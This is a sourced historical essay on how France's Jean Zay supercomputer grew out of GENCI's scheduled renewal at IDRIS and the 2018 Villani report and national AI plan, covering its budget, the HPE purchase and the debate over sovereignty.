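# Origins of the Jean Zay supercomputer in France's 2018 national AI strategy

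## The machine, its name and French public supercomputing before 2018

Jean Zay is a French public supercomputer for scientific simulation and artificial intelligence (AI). GENCI, a state-controlled company that buys computers for French research, acquired it from the American manufacturer Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) in January 2019 and owns it. IDRIS, a computing centre of the CNRS (France's national centre for scientific research), houses and runs it at Orsay, on the Saclay plateau south-west of Paris. The first users had access in July 2019 and normal service began on 1 October, according to *Au service de la recherche scientifique, l'innovation, et la compétitivité des entreprises* (Lavocat, Quentel and Proux, 2019). The machine was officially inaugurated on 24 January 2020. Extensions have since enlarged it about ninefold.

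In its press kit for the opening, *Inauguration de Jean Zay, l'un des supercalculateurs les plus puissants d'Europe* (2020), the CNRS presented Jean Zay as an integral part of AI for Humanity, the national AI plan that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2018 after a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani. In *Jean Zay supercomputer* (2025), it wrote that the machine had replaced Turing, an older computer at the same centre. Both accounts are accurate. The state of French research computing before 2018 helps show how far the plan produced a new machine for AI and how far it altered a replacement that was due anyway.

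### The name

IDRIS's two previous machines, Ada and Turing, were named after the computing pioneers Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing. Their successor was named after Jean Zay, a politician with no connection to computing. Born in Orléans in 1904, Zay practised law and entered parliament in 1932 for the centre-left Radical Party. In 1936 the Popular Front, an alliance of Socialists, Communists and Radicals, won the legislative elections. The new prime minister, Léon Blum, made Zay, then 31, minister of national education and fine arts. He held the post from June 1936 to September 1939.

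Zay's ministry included an under-secretary of state for research, a post held for the first three months by Irène Joliot-Curie and then by the physicist and Nobel laureate Jean Perrin. Perrin had been pressing governments to fund research for years, and had obtained a national fund for the sciences in 1930 and a national research council in 1933 (CNRS News, *Making sense of science*). With Zay's backing he prepared a single national organisation, and the government created the CNRS by decree on 19 October 1939, a few weeks into the war. Zay's signature is not on the decree (CNRS Le Journal), because he had left the ministry the month before to join the army. The CNRS (2021) nevertheless counts him and Perrin as its founding fathers.

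In June 1940, as France fell, Zay sailed for Morocco with other members of parliament who wanted to continue the war from North Africa. The Vichy regime, the French government that collaborated with Germany, had him arrested for desertion and imprisoned at Clermont-Ferrand, then Riom. On 20 June 1944 members of the Milice, Vichy's paramilitary force, took him from Riom on the pretext of a transfer and murdered him. An appeal court annulled his conviction in 1945. On 27 May 2015 France interred his remains in the Panthéon, the Paris mausoleum for national figures, where Perrin was already buried.

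In its press kit, the CNRS calls the machine's name a tribute to Zay as minister of education and fine arts, "and in that capacity co-founder of the CNRS". According to a CNRS text that Adrien republished in *Jean Zay supercomputer*, the occasion was the organisation's eightieth anniversary, which fell in 2019. The tribute therefore concerns the history of the institution that houses the machine and has no connection with AI or the 2018 plan.

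### Simulation, AI and the units of computing

A supercomputer is a dense stack of servers on a fast network. The servers all work at the same time, each on a small part of one problem, as Stéphane Requena, GENCI's director of innovation and technology, explained in CNRS News' *Supercomputers* (2019). Calculation on this scale is called high-performance computing (HPC).

Its traditional use is simulation. A climate model, for example, divides the atmosphere and the oceans into cells and applies the equations of physics to each cell, one time step after another. Neighbouring cells have to exchange results at every step, so the network matters as much as the processors. Smaller cells give a finer picture but require much more computation. Requena put the resolution of global climate models at about twenty kilometres and the goal at one kilometre. That change alone multiplies the number of cells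 covering the Earth's surface by 400.

AI training is a different kind of work. The program starts with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, and runs examples through it. After each batch it changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the network performs well. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers. Jamal Atif, who represented the CNRS on data science and AI, told CNRS News that scientists had traditionally devised algorithms on their own computers and then moved to a large machine, but that in AI they need the large machine to create the algorithm at all.

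The two uses favour different chips. A central processing unit (CPU) has a modest number of powerful cores, each able to follow a separate, complicated sequence of instructions. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once, which suits the tables of numbers in a neural network. Simulations can gain from GPUs too, but often only after their developers have rewritten programs that may be decades old. In its *Plan stratégique 2019-2023*, GENCI judged the success of GPUs "undeniable" for AI projects but still limited to certain applications in pure HPC. A buyer who thought only of the existing users would therefore have had good reason to spend most of the money on CPUs.

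Supercomputer size is usually measured in petaflop/s, with one petaflop/s equal to a million billion arithmetic operations per second. The CNRS equated 14 petaflop/s with 35,000 desktop computers. Such figures normally give peak speed, the rate at which the chips would calculate if they never had to wait for data, and real programs run slower. According to HPCwire (2021), the CPU-only part of Jean Zay reached 3.05 petaflop/s out of a theoretical 4.87 in the test used for the Top500, the world ranking of supercomputers.

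A computer's speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it uses. Computers store numbers in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. Simulations generally use 64 bits, because each step starts from the rounded results of the last one and small errors can build up. Training can use less precise numbers, since each correction to the network is only an estimate, and chip makers have designed for this. The Nvidia A100, a GPU that GENCI added to Jean Zay in 2021, offered up to 20 times the AI throughput of the previous generation in a reduced-precision format, but only 2.5 times the speed at 64 bits, according to HPCwire. A total in 64-bit petaflop/s, the convention for research machines, therefore understates what GPUs can do for AI.

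Computing centres allocate time in core-hours (one CPU core for one hour) or GPU-hours (one GPU for one hour). Four GPUs running for a day use 96 GPU-hours. Allocations for simulation are large. According to Proux, Théodorou and Voury (2020), in *GENCI*, the average project under GENCI's regular procedure received 5 million core-hours, enough to occupy 10,000 cores for three weeks. The two units cannot simply be added together, because a GPU does far more arithmetic in an hour than a CPU core.

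### GENCI and the national centres

GENCI (Grand équipement national de calcul intensif, roughly "large national facility for intensive computing") is a civil company created in 2007. The state holds 49 per cent through the research ministry. The CEA (the public research body for atomic and alternative energies) and the CNRS hold 20 per cent each, the universities 10 per cent, and Inria (the national institute for computer science) 1 per cent.

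The company has no computing centre of its own. GENCI's *Who we are* explains that it chooses and pays for the machines, while three national centres, which belong to its shareholders, house and operate them. The slides for GENCI's *Forum utilisateurs 2017* (2017), a meeting with researchers that October, describe the system five months before the AI plan. The table combines figures from the slides, Lavocat and colleagues, and CNRS Images, the CNRS picture library.

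| Centre | Parent body | Location | Machines in 2017 | Peak (petaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CINES | Universities | Montpellier | Occigen | 3.5 |
| TGCC | CEA | Bruyères-le-Châtel | Curie | 1.7 |
| IDRIS | CNRS | Orsay | Ada and Turing | 1.49 |

IDRIS, which the CNRS founded in 1993, had the smallest share, a little over a fifth of the total. It supplied more than a quarter of the capacity open to French users through the national procedure, because four fifths of Curie's time went to PRACE, a European partnership that allocated computing time to scientists across the continent.

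In October 2017, before the plan, GENCI had a budget of €30 million a year, compared with the €39 million reported in accounts from 2019 and 2020. The €30 million was planned over ten years, but in practice GENCI had €28 million a year because the state held some of the money back as a precaution. Half went on equipment and half on running costs, though the centres still bore most of the cost of operation. A separate grant of €30 million over five years paid for data storage, which GENCI had taken on in 2016.

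Researchers paid nothing for computing time, storage or technical support, as long as they published their results. Companies could apply on the same terms for open research. Teams seeking a large allocation applied in one of two sessions a year, with a single application for all three centres. Eleven committees, one for each group of disciplines, judged the scientific quality of the proposals with help from about 140 experts, and another committee then divided up the available hours. The stages GENCI listed add up to nearly four months. About 600 projects and 2,800 users a year went through this procedure. Teams could also apply for a smaller "preparatory" allocation to test and adapt programs.

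Demand for computing time exceeded supply every year from 2010 to 2017. In 2016 researchers asked for 2,422 million hours, on GENCI's standardised scale, and 1,244 million were available; in 2017 they asked for 1,897 million and 1,514 million were available. Fluid mechanics accounted for a third of the requests. The "other applications" category, which included computer science, health and a few smaller fields, made up 9 per cent. Simulation users would therefore have wanted time on any new machine at IDRIS, whatever happened in AI.

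### IDRIS on the eve of the plan

IDRIS installed two IBM machines, Ada and Turing, in autumn 2012 and had them in service from 2013. Turing, a Blue Gene/Q, had 98,304 fairly slow cores with one gigabyte of memory each, and suited programs that could split a problem into tens of thousands of pieces. Its peak was 1.258 petaflop/s, according to CNRS Images (2019). Ada had 10,624 faster cores with four or eight gigabytes each, and suited programs that needed more memory and could not be split into as many pieces. Its peak was 0.23 petaflop/s, according to CNRS Images (2012).

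The pair started at about 1 petaflop/s and reached the total only after Turing was extended in autumn 2014, according to CNRS Images (2015). GENCI rounds the total down to 1.48 petaflop/s and dates it to 2013, before the extension. Both machines computed on CPU cores. By 2017 they were in their fifth year, and GENCI already planned to renew the equipment at IDRIS in 2019.

The newest national machine, Joliot-Curie, offered AI researchers little more. Its two sections used different types of Intel processor, and neither contained GPUs. Joliot-Curie, which succeeded Curie at the CEA centre, brought 9.4 petaflop/s in 2018 and raised the national total to about 14, according to GENCI's *Au service de la recherche & de l'innovation* (2018). IDRIS's share of national capacity fell to about a tenth.

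IDRIS did have a test platform, Ouessant, which GENCI had set up so that researchers could try out a possible future architecture. It consisted of twelve IBM servers, each with four Nvidia P100 GPUs. Its peak performance was 0.245 petaflop/s, slightly more than that of Ada's 332 servers. In October 2017, GENCI counted 19 preparatory projects on Ouessant, six of them in AI. At least a handful of AI teams had therefore used GPUs at IDRIS before Jean Zay, although Denis Girou, the centre's director until the end of 2019, later said in the CNRS press kit that the AI community had had no experience of the national centres before then. That may well be true of production machines.

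GENCI had also begun to think about combining the two fields. At the same meeting in October 2017, Requena presented a slide on the "convergence" of HPC and data processing, with AI added in brackets. He listed practical obstacles, including how to run both communities' software side by side and how to manage a machine's resources between them. People at GENCI were thus discussing a converged machine, one that serves both simulation and AI, before Villani delivered his report, but the hardware available for AI was still a test platform of 48 GPUs.

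## What the Villani report asked for

Villani was already at work when GENCI met its users in October 2017. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked him to propose a French and European strategy for AI, in a parliamentary mission that ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani told a parliamentary hearing in April 2018 that the mission was extended from four months to six because the subject was complex, and that the extra time had let his team work closely with the government before it announced its own plan (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018).

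### The mission and the work it drew on

Villani had a team of six. Marc Schoenauer was a research director at Inria. Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin came from the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. They travelled as far as Palo Alto and Beijing and consulted the public online. The technology consultant Olivier Ezratty put the number of people they interviewed at 420 in *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a long review on his blog, Opinions Libres.

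*Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2018), published in English as *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, covers industry, research, employment, ecology, ethics and inclusion. Its main proposal for research was a network of four to six interdisciplinary AI institutes, called the 3IA institutes. About two of its more than 230 pages cover computing for research.

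In his foreword, Villani acknowledged several earlier documents, two of them from 2017. One came from France IA, a government initiative started by Axelle Lemaire, then secretary of state for digital affairs, which produced a report and a plan that March. According to Villani, the initiative envisaged investing €1.5 billion over about ten years. The other came from the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices, a joint body of the two chambers. Its rapporteurs, the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot, also reported in March 2017 and stressed the need to explain AI to the public. Villani was the office's first vice-president by the time he presented his own report.

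Villani and colleagues cited GENIAL (Grand Équipement National pour l'Intelligence Artificielle, or "large national facility for artificial intelligence") as the precedent for their computing proposals. Its name was modelled on GENCI's. A working group of Allistène, the alliance of French research bodies in digital science, had proposed it as an infrastructure for high-performance data analysis. Villani's team described its own recommendation as fairly close to GENIAL and wrote that it could reuse most of the text "word for word". The idea of a national computer for AI was therefore circulating among the research bodies before Villani included it in his report to the prime minister.

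### The argument for more computing

The case for computing began with recruitment. Companies, many of them foreign, were hiring researchers away from French public laboratories, and Villani and colleagues conceded that the state could not match the salaries. The 3IA institutes would have to compete on working conditions by offering almost unlimited computing, minimal administration and help with settling in, particularly for people arriving from abroad. The team judged that large private laboratories had vastly greater computing facilities than public ones. Those companies also had data from their own platforms that public researchers could not obtain. The team therefore recommended that the institutes offer dedicated computing facilities and pool open datasets.

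Villani's team distinguished between training a model and inference, which means running the finished model. Inference needs far less hardware and can even be done on a phone. Training depends heavily on the number of specialised processors available, which in 2018 were mainly GPUs, so the size of computing facilities limits researchers' productivity.

Training jobs that would occupy most of a supercomputer, typically using thousands of GPUs, were rare and concerned only part of AI research. The great majority needed only dozens. Ouessant, the test platform at IDRIS, had 48 GPUs, so it could have accommodated one ordinary project, or perhaps a few small ones at a time.

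Villani and colleagues concluded that the government should meet two complementary needs and not confuse them: a supercomputer "designed and dedicated entirely to AI", and a cloud suited to AI, where users rent computing power remotely from a provider. By this reasoning, the cloud would serve most projects and the supercomputer a minority. The report's summary nevertheless describes the supercomputer as essential and the cloud as its complement.

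The two positions can be reconciled, because a large machine can also run many small jobs side by side. A thousand GPUs can serve twenty projects of fifty GPUs each. A shared machine is less suited to researchers who want an unusual set-up immediately, and the team eventually assigned that need to the cloud.

### The specification for the supercomputer

Villani and colleagues' first requirement was a machine built specifically for AI applications. They wrote that the architectures of such machines "differ notably" from those of classic HPC supercomputers, and stressed the difference again a few lines later. Private companies specialising in the field would have to help design the machine to a specification written for AI.

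The second was that the machine serve only French research, starting with the members of the 3IA institutes. Industrial partners could use it in joint projects with those members. Access would be free. The team argued that opening a machine more widely and charging some users makes it much less flexible to use, and that only a free service limited to research could be simple in both its paperwork and its daily work.

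They offered this as a lesson from practice without explaining the mechanism, but the reason can be inferred. A centre that sells computing time has to meter it, draw up contracts, guarantee customers a level of service and keep commercial work apart from subsidised research. Each duty adds rules for every user. GENCI already charged nothing for open research, so its pricing was close to what the team wanted.

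The specification mentions GENCI only as a possible manager. In the English edition on the AI for Humanity site, technical management "may be delegated to an organization like" GENCI. GENCI already had engineers and administrators with many of the necessary skills, but Villani and colleagues thought it would have to learn the particular needs of AI, and they named three. The operator should renew the hardware continually, whereas traditional centres replaced a machine every several years. It should keep the software up to date with the latest algorithms. It should also store data securely enough for French companies to entrust it with their own data for research, on the model of TeraLab, an existing platform for work on large datasets.

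Finally, access should be as flexible as possible. The team adopted GENIAL's mechanism, which divided the machine in two. Researchers could use one part without prior approval, and the operator would check afterwards how they had used it. They would reserve time on the other part in advance. GENCI reviewed large requests twice a year, so this mechanism departed much further from its habits than free access did.

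Some independent evidence suggests that such procedures kept AI researchers away. In a July 2018 review of its work on deep learning, CRIANN (2018), the regional computing centre in Normandy, reported that the region's main computer science laboratories, LITIS and GREYC, had historically made little use of its machines. Their researchers found it too constraining to submit a scientific application, queue jobs to run unattended, and work without administrator rights, which limited how they could set up the system. Yet the heads of the laboratories knew that their teams needed ever more capacity. This is one region's experience, but it matches the concern of the Allistène group. According to Proux and colleagues, GENCI later created its "dynamic access" procedure on that group's recommendation.

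The specification set no budget, date or site, and its only indication of size was the remark about thousands of GPUs. It also did not mention GENCI's plans for IDRIS. In March 2018, two separate projects were therefore planned, a scheduled replacement for Ada and Turing and a new machine reserved for AI. Nothing in the Villani report suggested merging them, and its repeated distinction between AI and traditional HPC seemed to favour keeping them separate.

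### The cloud and the preference for a European supplier

The supercomputer would not meet every need. Researchers also used commercial services such as Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure to run quick experiments, often with what Villani and colleagues called "exotic" combinations of hardware and software. Villani's group proposed that the state negotiate a pass to a private cloud. Each research team would receive an allowance of computing time and storage based on its needs, which it could adjust.

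The team also wanted to develop the cloud at European level, in partnership with a European specialist, so that public research would become an early customer for a European AI industry. In a separate chapter on industry, they argued that running data centres is expensive and specialised, and that small organisations waste money and energy by building their own. In their view, the public sector should therefore pool its needs and rely on specialists. The leading specialists were American and Chinese, but a public-private partnership could help a European competitor to emerge. According to the experts consulted, only the French company OVH then seemed able to compete internationally.

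Villani and colleagues did not require the research supercomputer to be European. They asked for private specialists to design it and did not say where those companies should come from. In the chapter on chips, they separately suggested an innovation challenge to encourage new chip designs, which might produce a supercomputer, or small embedded computers, using only European technology. Their example was China's Sunway TaihuLight, which had reached first place in the Top500 with Chinese components, although China did not have the most advanced manufacturing. A European-only rule would have been hard to satisfy for a research machine needed soon, since the same chapter says that European companies had abandoned advanced digital semiconductors.

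### Reception

Ezratty reviewed the report within days of its publication. He praised the quality of the team and the introduction, but thought the industrial strategy was thin and too focused on the French market. He said the chapter on chips clearly explained what was at stake in new kinds of processor, but complained that it ended by proposing a supercomputer. This "verges on the off-topic", he wrote, because it shifted from a worldwide industrial contest to equipping local researchers. He wondered whether the idea came from Atos-Bull, the French supercomputer manufacturer, or from researchers who wanted to train their networks without using American companies' clouds.

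He also expected the machine to contain American parts, probably from Intel and Nvidia, and to be obsolete on the day it opened. He cited as an example Nvidia's new DGX-2, a single server with 16 GPUs that offered 2 petaflop/s at low precision for $400,000. He was not very interested in a generic supercomputer and would have preferred an original one that advanced a less routine field than training ordinary neural networks.

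Part of this criticism confuses two proposals. The challenge in the chapter on chips was industrial policy, and it excluded American parts by definition. The machine in the chapter on research was meant to equip local researchers, so doing that is not a flaw. The prediction that this machine would use American parts was correct, as the purchase from HPE and the Nvidia GPUs later showed. The point about obsolescence applies to any supercomputer, and Villani and colleagues had anticipated it by asking for continual renewal.

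Opinions Libres was equally sceptical about the institutes that were to be the machine's first users. Ezratty argued that more than half of Inria already worked on AI and that AI research teams rarely had more than fifteen people. He feared that the 3IA institutes would add another cumbersome layer to a research system that was already hard to understand. He attributed such weaknesses to the way the report was prepared. Everyone at the hearings had defended their own interests, he wrote, and the researchers had been heard best because two of them, Villani and Schoenauer, were writing the report. That may help explain why the report adopted a proposal from the research bodies almost unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the need was real.

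Villani defended the report on 5 April 2018 before the parliamentary office and the economic affairs committee of the National Assembly. He described research as the most urgent priority. He welcomed the laboratories or investments that DeepMind, Fujitsu and Samsung had just announced in France, but warned that these companies would absorb the country's researchers unless public research improved. He called investment in research equipment "very important" and put the gap in hardware spending between the United States and the whole of Europe at tens of billions of dollars.

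The deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel asked Villani what the proposals would cost. He replied that the team had made many estimates but left them out because the sums differed so much in scale that a total would have mixed "cabbages and carrots". He preferred to compare the government's announcement with France IA, saying the announcement offered the same €1.5 billion but over a single five-year presidential term. Parliament therefore had no published estimate for the supercomputer to compare with what the government eventually spent.

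Another deputy, Huguette Tiegna, raised AI's energy consumption. Villani answered that concentrating calculations in a dedicated centre was more efficient than scattering them, and that such a centre could reuse its heat. This argument supports shared facilities in general, whether commercial or national. The minutes of the Assemblée nationale record no discussion of the proposed supercomputer itself during the session, which lasted an hour and three-quarters.

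Five years later, the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, gave a more favourable verdict. In a passage reproduced in GENCI's *2025, année charnière pour l’Intelligence artificielle au service de la science* (2026), the auditors called the creation of a supercomputer under the national AI strategy a relevant measure that met a real need, and said that a consultation of AI researchers had confirmed this. However, they were judging Jean Zay, which served simulation as well as AI, not the dedicated machine that Villani had requested.

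## From presidential plan to signed contract, March 2018 to January 2019

President Macron presented AI for Humanity at the Collège de France in Paris on 29 March 2018, the day after the Villani report came out. He promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI over his five-year term, and Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence* mentions another €500 million of private funding. GENCI signed the contract for Jean Zay just over nine months later. By then, Villani's dedicated AI machine had become part of a purchase GENCI had already scheduled for IDRIS.

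### The speech and the request to GENCI

Computing does not seem to have been one of Macron's main promises. The French government's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), a press file from that November, gives examples of the priorities he had set out, including a network of institutes in four or five places, individual research chairs, more open public data, and permission for public researchers to spend half their time on private projects instead of a fifth. A supercomputer is not among them, but since these are only examples, Macron may still have mentioned one. Gilles Thiebaut, the head of HPE in France, later described the strategy of Macron and his research minister, Frédérique Vidal, as including a supercomputer designed for AI and easier access to a European cloud service. Those were the two computing proposals in the Villani report.

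Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the strategy across ministries, told Villani and his parliamentary colleagues in September 2019 that the government had allocated about €700 million of the €1.5 billion to research, €400 million to defence and €290 million to the economy. He said most of the rest was for public services, including health, and described the total as additional spending that came with the strategy (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, 2019).

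After the speech, the research ministry asked GENCI to act on one of Villani's recommendations. In its 2026 account of the machine's origins, GENCI described the task as giving French AI researchers access to powerful computing. The Villani report had recommended a machine designed and reserved for AI, so this broader request left GENCI free to provide the computing in another way.

At some point between the end of March and late November 2018, GENCI departed from Villani's advice and chose a single machine for AI researchers and simulation users. GENCI said it did so because its staff had concluded, after talking to representatives of the AI researchers, that the two groups' hardware needs could converge, and because it was running a tender for a new supercomputer at IDRIS, to be installed during 2019. It added the AI requirements to that tender. It expected a shared machine to save money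 and energy and to bring the two groups closer together.

### The research strategy of November 2018

Vidal presented the research part of the plan in Toulouse on 28 November 2018. It aimed to keep France among the world's top five countries for AI expertise and to make it the European leader in AI research. The total budget was €1,023 million up to 2022, with €665 million from the state and the rest from partners such as companies and the European Commission. The largest item was the 3IA institutes, at €300 million, and computing came to €198 million.

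The French government announced that GENCI would install one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers at IDRIS in early 2019, with more than a thousand GPUs and a speed above 10 petaflop/s. The announcement's heading called it "a supercomputer dedicated to artificial intelligence", but the paragraph below said the machine would extend the traditional uses of high-performance computing to new uses in AI. By April 2020, Proux and colleagues at GENCI were describing it more accurately as "partly" dedicated to AI.

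The computing chapter also promised €25 million for support teams in the research bodies and a special access procedure for AI researchers. It did not include the cloud service that Villani's team had wanted alongside the supercomputer. When Pailhès appeared before parliament ten months later, the senator Stéphane Piednoir said that the idea of a sovereign national cloud had been almost abandoned. Pailhès answered that a single national provider could not meet every need in such a competitive market, and that the French company OVH was a twentieth the size of Amazon's cloud business.

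Facebook was to contribute $3 million to increase the computing power available for AI. A separate gift of $2 million was to pay for a competition to build datasets on sustainable development. The company had run an AI laboratory in Paris since 2015, and in May 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said he wanted to support French public research. Yet the Villani report had justified public computing partly by the need to stop such companies from hiring away public researchers. Pailhès acknowledged that they had recruited many. He said the government would rather they did so in Paris, where the researchers might later start a company or return to public research, than lose those people to California or London.

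### Where the computing money was meant to go

The press file gives two totals for computing. The text puts the promised joint investment with the European Commission at "more than €170 million" by 2022, while a table at the end gives €198 million, of which €115 million was to come from the French state. *Intelligence artificielle*, the ministry's September 2020 answer to a written question from the deputy Éric Pauget, still used the €170 million figure.

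Of the €198 million, €160 million was for a different computer. Within four years, GENCI was to invest in an exascale machine, one capable of at least 1,000 petaflop/s, through EuroHPC, a joint European undertaking for supercomputers. France and the Commission would each contribute €80 million. The machine's full cost was higher, because it would also be used for simulation. The French government explained that it had counted only the estimated share of the machine that would be used for AI.

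The file gives no amount for Jean Zay, but its other figures suggest €10 million. That is what remains of the French state's €115 million after subtracting the money for exascale and the support teams. The €83 million from outside the state matches the Commission's €80 million plus Facebook's gift, worth a little under €3 million.

| Item | French state (€m) | Other sources (€m) | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
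| Exascale machine, estimated AI share | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Support teams | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Facebook gift | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remainder, presumably Jean Zay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 115 | 83 | 198 |

This inference assumes that the computing budget includes the €25 million for support teams. If it doesn't, the remainder for Jean Zay would be €35 million. The smaller figure fits better because it also explains the two totals. Subtracting the support teams' €25 million from €198 million leaves €173 million, which matches the other total of "more than €170 million".

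The price of the machine also suggests that the AI plan contributed about €13 million rather than €35 million plus Facebook's gift. Thiebaut's announcement of the contract gave no price, but a later statement sets an upper limit. When GENCI ordered a large extension from the French company Eviden in 2024, GENCI's chief executive, Philippe Lavocat, said the €40 million cost equalled everything invested in Jean Zay until then, according to wallstreet-online's *GENCI and CNRS choose Eviden to make the Jean Zay supercomputer*. That total included the earlier extensions, so the original contract must have cost less. A contribution of €13 million would have been roughly a third of the total, whereas €35 million plus Facebook's gift would have paid for almost all of it, and GENCI would have needed hardly any of the money it had set aside for renewing IDRIS.

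GENCI's budget allows another rough check. At the 2017 rate of about €15 million a year, GENCI would have had €90 million for equipment from 2018 to 2023. It planned one renewal and one extension at each of its three centres in that period. An equal split would give each centre €30 million, about €10 million less than Jean Zay had cost by 2024. But GENCI did not promise equal shares, and according to Dayde its budget had risen to €39 million by 2019, so the close match may be a coincidence.

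It is also unclear whether the €10 million was new money. The ministry counted part of the exascale machine as AI spending because researchers would use part of it for AI. It could have done the same with Jean Zay by relabelling some of GENCI's ordinary budget. Pailhès described the €1.5 billion as additional spending, and GENCI's budget rose. Both facts suggest the money was new, but neither proves it.

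The Cour des comptes reviewed the research strategy in a report dated 6 April 2023, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023). The passage that GENCI later quoted from the report contains no amounts, so it does not show how the cost was divided.

The exascale machine, now called Alice Recoque, is years late. GENCI launched the tender in September 2024 and planned installation for early 2027 (Lechantre, 2025). In 2026, GENCI was still looking for a storage supplier (Patterno, *Unified Storage System for Exaflop Computer Alice Recoque*, 2026). Of the two machines, therefore, only Jean Zay, which apparently received the smaller share of the money, opened within the period of the plan.

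### The purchase procedure and the contract

GENCI bought Jean Zay through a competitive dialogue, a public purchasing procedure for buyers that know what they need but not which technical solution would be best. The buyer publishes a notice, selects qualified candidates and discusses possible solutions with each of them separately. Once satisfied that the solutions can meet its needs, it ends the discussions, asks for final offers and chooses between them on criteria it has already announced. The procedure suits supercomputers because manufacturers combine processors, networks and storage in different ways and often propose chips that are not yet on sale.

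GENCI had already used this procedure to buy Occigen, the machine at the Montpellier centre, from the French manufacturer Bull, according to CINES's *Rapport d'activité* (2024). Another purchase, which GENCI led in 2018 for several European centres, gives an idea of the pace. PPI4HPC's *Contract notice* required candidates to attend a meeting in November 2018 and submit initial proposals in January 2019. Three rounds of individual meetings would follow before the final offers.

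GENCI signed the contract with HPE on 8 January 2019, according to both CNRS Images' *The new Jean Zay supercomputer at the IDRIS* and AFIA's *Programme national de recherche en IA* (2019), a set of slides from Inria. Thiebaut reports in *Powerful Supercomputing to Propel France's High-Performance Computing (HPC) & Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2019) that Vidal attended the signing with Lavocat and Antoine Petit, the head of the CNRS. The government had promised a machine in "early 2019", but HPE was not due to install it until June.

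The contract was signed only six weeks after Vidal's presentation in Toulouse, and GENCI could hardly have started and finished a competitive dialogue in that time. The government had also named the site, the minimum speed and the approximate number of GPUs in November. The purchase was therefore already well advanced when the government announced it in the research strategy. If the AI plan influenced the machine, it did so earlier, through the ministry's request in the spring.

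### Whether the plan caused the purchase

GENCI would almost certainly have bought a new supercomputer for IDRIS even without the AI plan, which neither created the project nor brought it forward. In October 2017, GENCI's ten-year programme listed a renewal at IDRIS in 2019 and an extension in 2021, and another slide from the same meeting mentioned a tender for IDRIS in 2018. Two years later, Lavocat and colleagues showed the programme again, with the same two dates for IDRIS. By then GENCI had added the exascale machine, to be housed at the CEA centre in 2022 or 2023, and the programme no longer listed an extension planned for Montpellier in 2023.

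Yet the same presentation by Lavocat and colleagues lists AI for Humanity and the Villani report as the first milestone in Jean Zay's history, ahead of the contract. Thiebaut called the design and delivery of the machine a "direct response" to the government's AI strategy, and Pailhès listed the purchase among the strategy's achievements. All had reasons to emphasise the link, since HPE was promoting a sale, Pailhès was reporting progress to parliament, and GENCI depends on the ministry for much of its money. These motives do not make the link false, but the renewal programme is better evidence on the existence and date of the purchase, because GENCI wrote it before there was an AI plan to link the purchase to.

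The plan's effect is easier to see in the machine's design. GENCI wrote that it had added the AI requirements to the tender. The contract provided for 1,044 GPUs, four in each of 261 servers. In TechTarget's *France, HPE are building Europe's most powerful AI supercomputer*, Dan Olds, an analyst at the consultancy OrionX, said that four GPUs per server was at least double the number in a typical scientific machine and gave more weight to AI. Stéphane Requena of GENCI told TechTarget that the machine would first serve more than 300 researchers developing AI models, and then over 1,000 who used AI methods in their work.

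GENCI's other large project of 2019 extended Joliot-Curie, the machine at the CEA centre, by nearly 13 petaflop/s, but included only 128 GPUs, for AI and for processing simulation results. IDRIS received eight times as many. The comparison isn't perfect, since GENCI deliberately gave its centres different types of machine and IDRIS already had the GPU test platform, Ouessant. In October 2017, after tests on Ouessant, GENCI had noted "positive" prospects for a system combining IBM's next processors with Volta, the generation of Nvidia GPUs that Jean Zay later used. Some GPUs would probably have gone to IDRIS without Macron's plan, but a thousand would have been a surprising choice for a centre whose users mostly ran simulations on CPUs.

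GENCI's account does not give the date of the contract notice. During a competitive dialogue, a buyer can refine its requirements but cannot change the basic terms of the notice without being unfair to companies that decided not to apply. If the notice appeared before the end of March 2018, GENCI must have fitted AI into a procedure designed for a traditional replacement. If it appeared later, GENCI could have written AI into the specification from the beginning. The word "integrated" in its account fits either case. The losing bidders and their offers are also unknown, so it is impossible to tell whether the AI requirements helped HPE win.

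### An American supplier for "sovereign" computing

Lavocat and colleagues listed "sovereign" computing power for French AI research among the machine's objectives, but US companies supplied most of it. HPE built the machine with processors and a network from Intel, GPUs from Nvidia and storage from DataDirect Networks. The French manufacturer Atos-Bull would have been an obvious alternative, because it had supplied GENCI's two previous large machines, Occigen and Joliot-Curie.

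GENCI seems to have used "sovereign" in a narrower sense, to mean a machine that France owns, keeps on its territory and allocates by its own rules. The same slides describe all three of GENCI's centres as sovereign, whoever built their computers. Owning such a machine has an advantage over renting from an American cloud company, which can change its prices and conditions, but it does not make France independent of American firms for spare parts or the next generation of chips.

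The government's own statements were less consistent. In 2019 Pailhès placed sovereignty among the less central aims of the AI strategy and said that France wanted to master the technology for certain strategic uses. Open research, whose results users must publish, is far from the most sensitive of these. But in its 2020 reply to Pauget, the ministry put the danger to sovereignty from using "solutions from elsewhere" first among the issues facing French AI policy. Further down, it cited the supercomputer at IDRIS as part of the response, without naming its manufacturer.

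GENCI also had limited freedom to prefer a French company. European public procurement law requires equal treatment of bidders, and a World Trade Organization agreement extends much of that protection to American firms. Thiebaut stressed HPE's presence in France, including a centre for supercomputing and AI in Grenoble and a marketplace for French suppliers of AI products. These arguments concerned jobs and investment and did not resolve the question of technological dependence.

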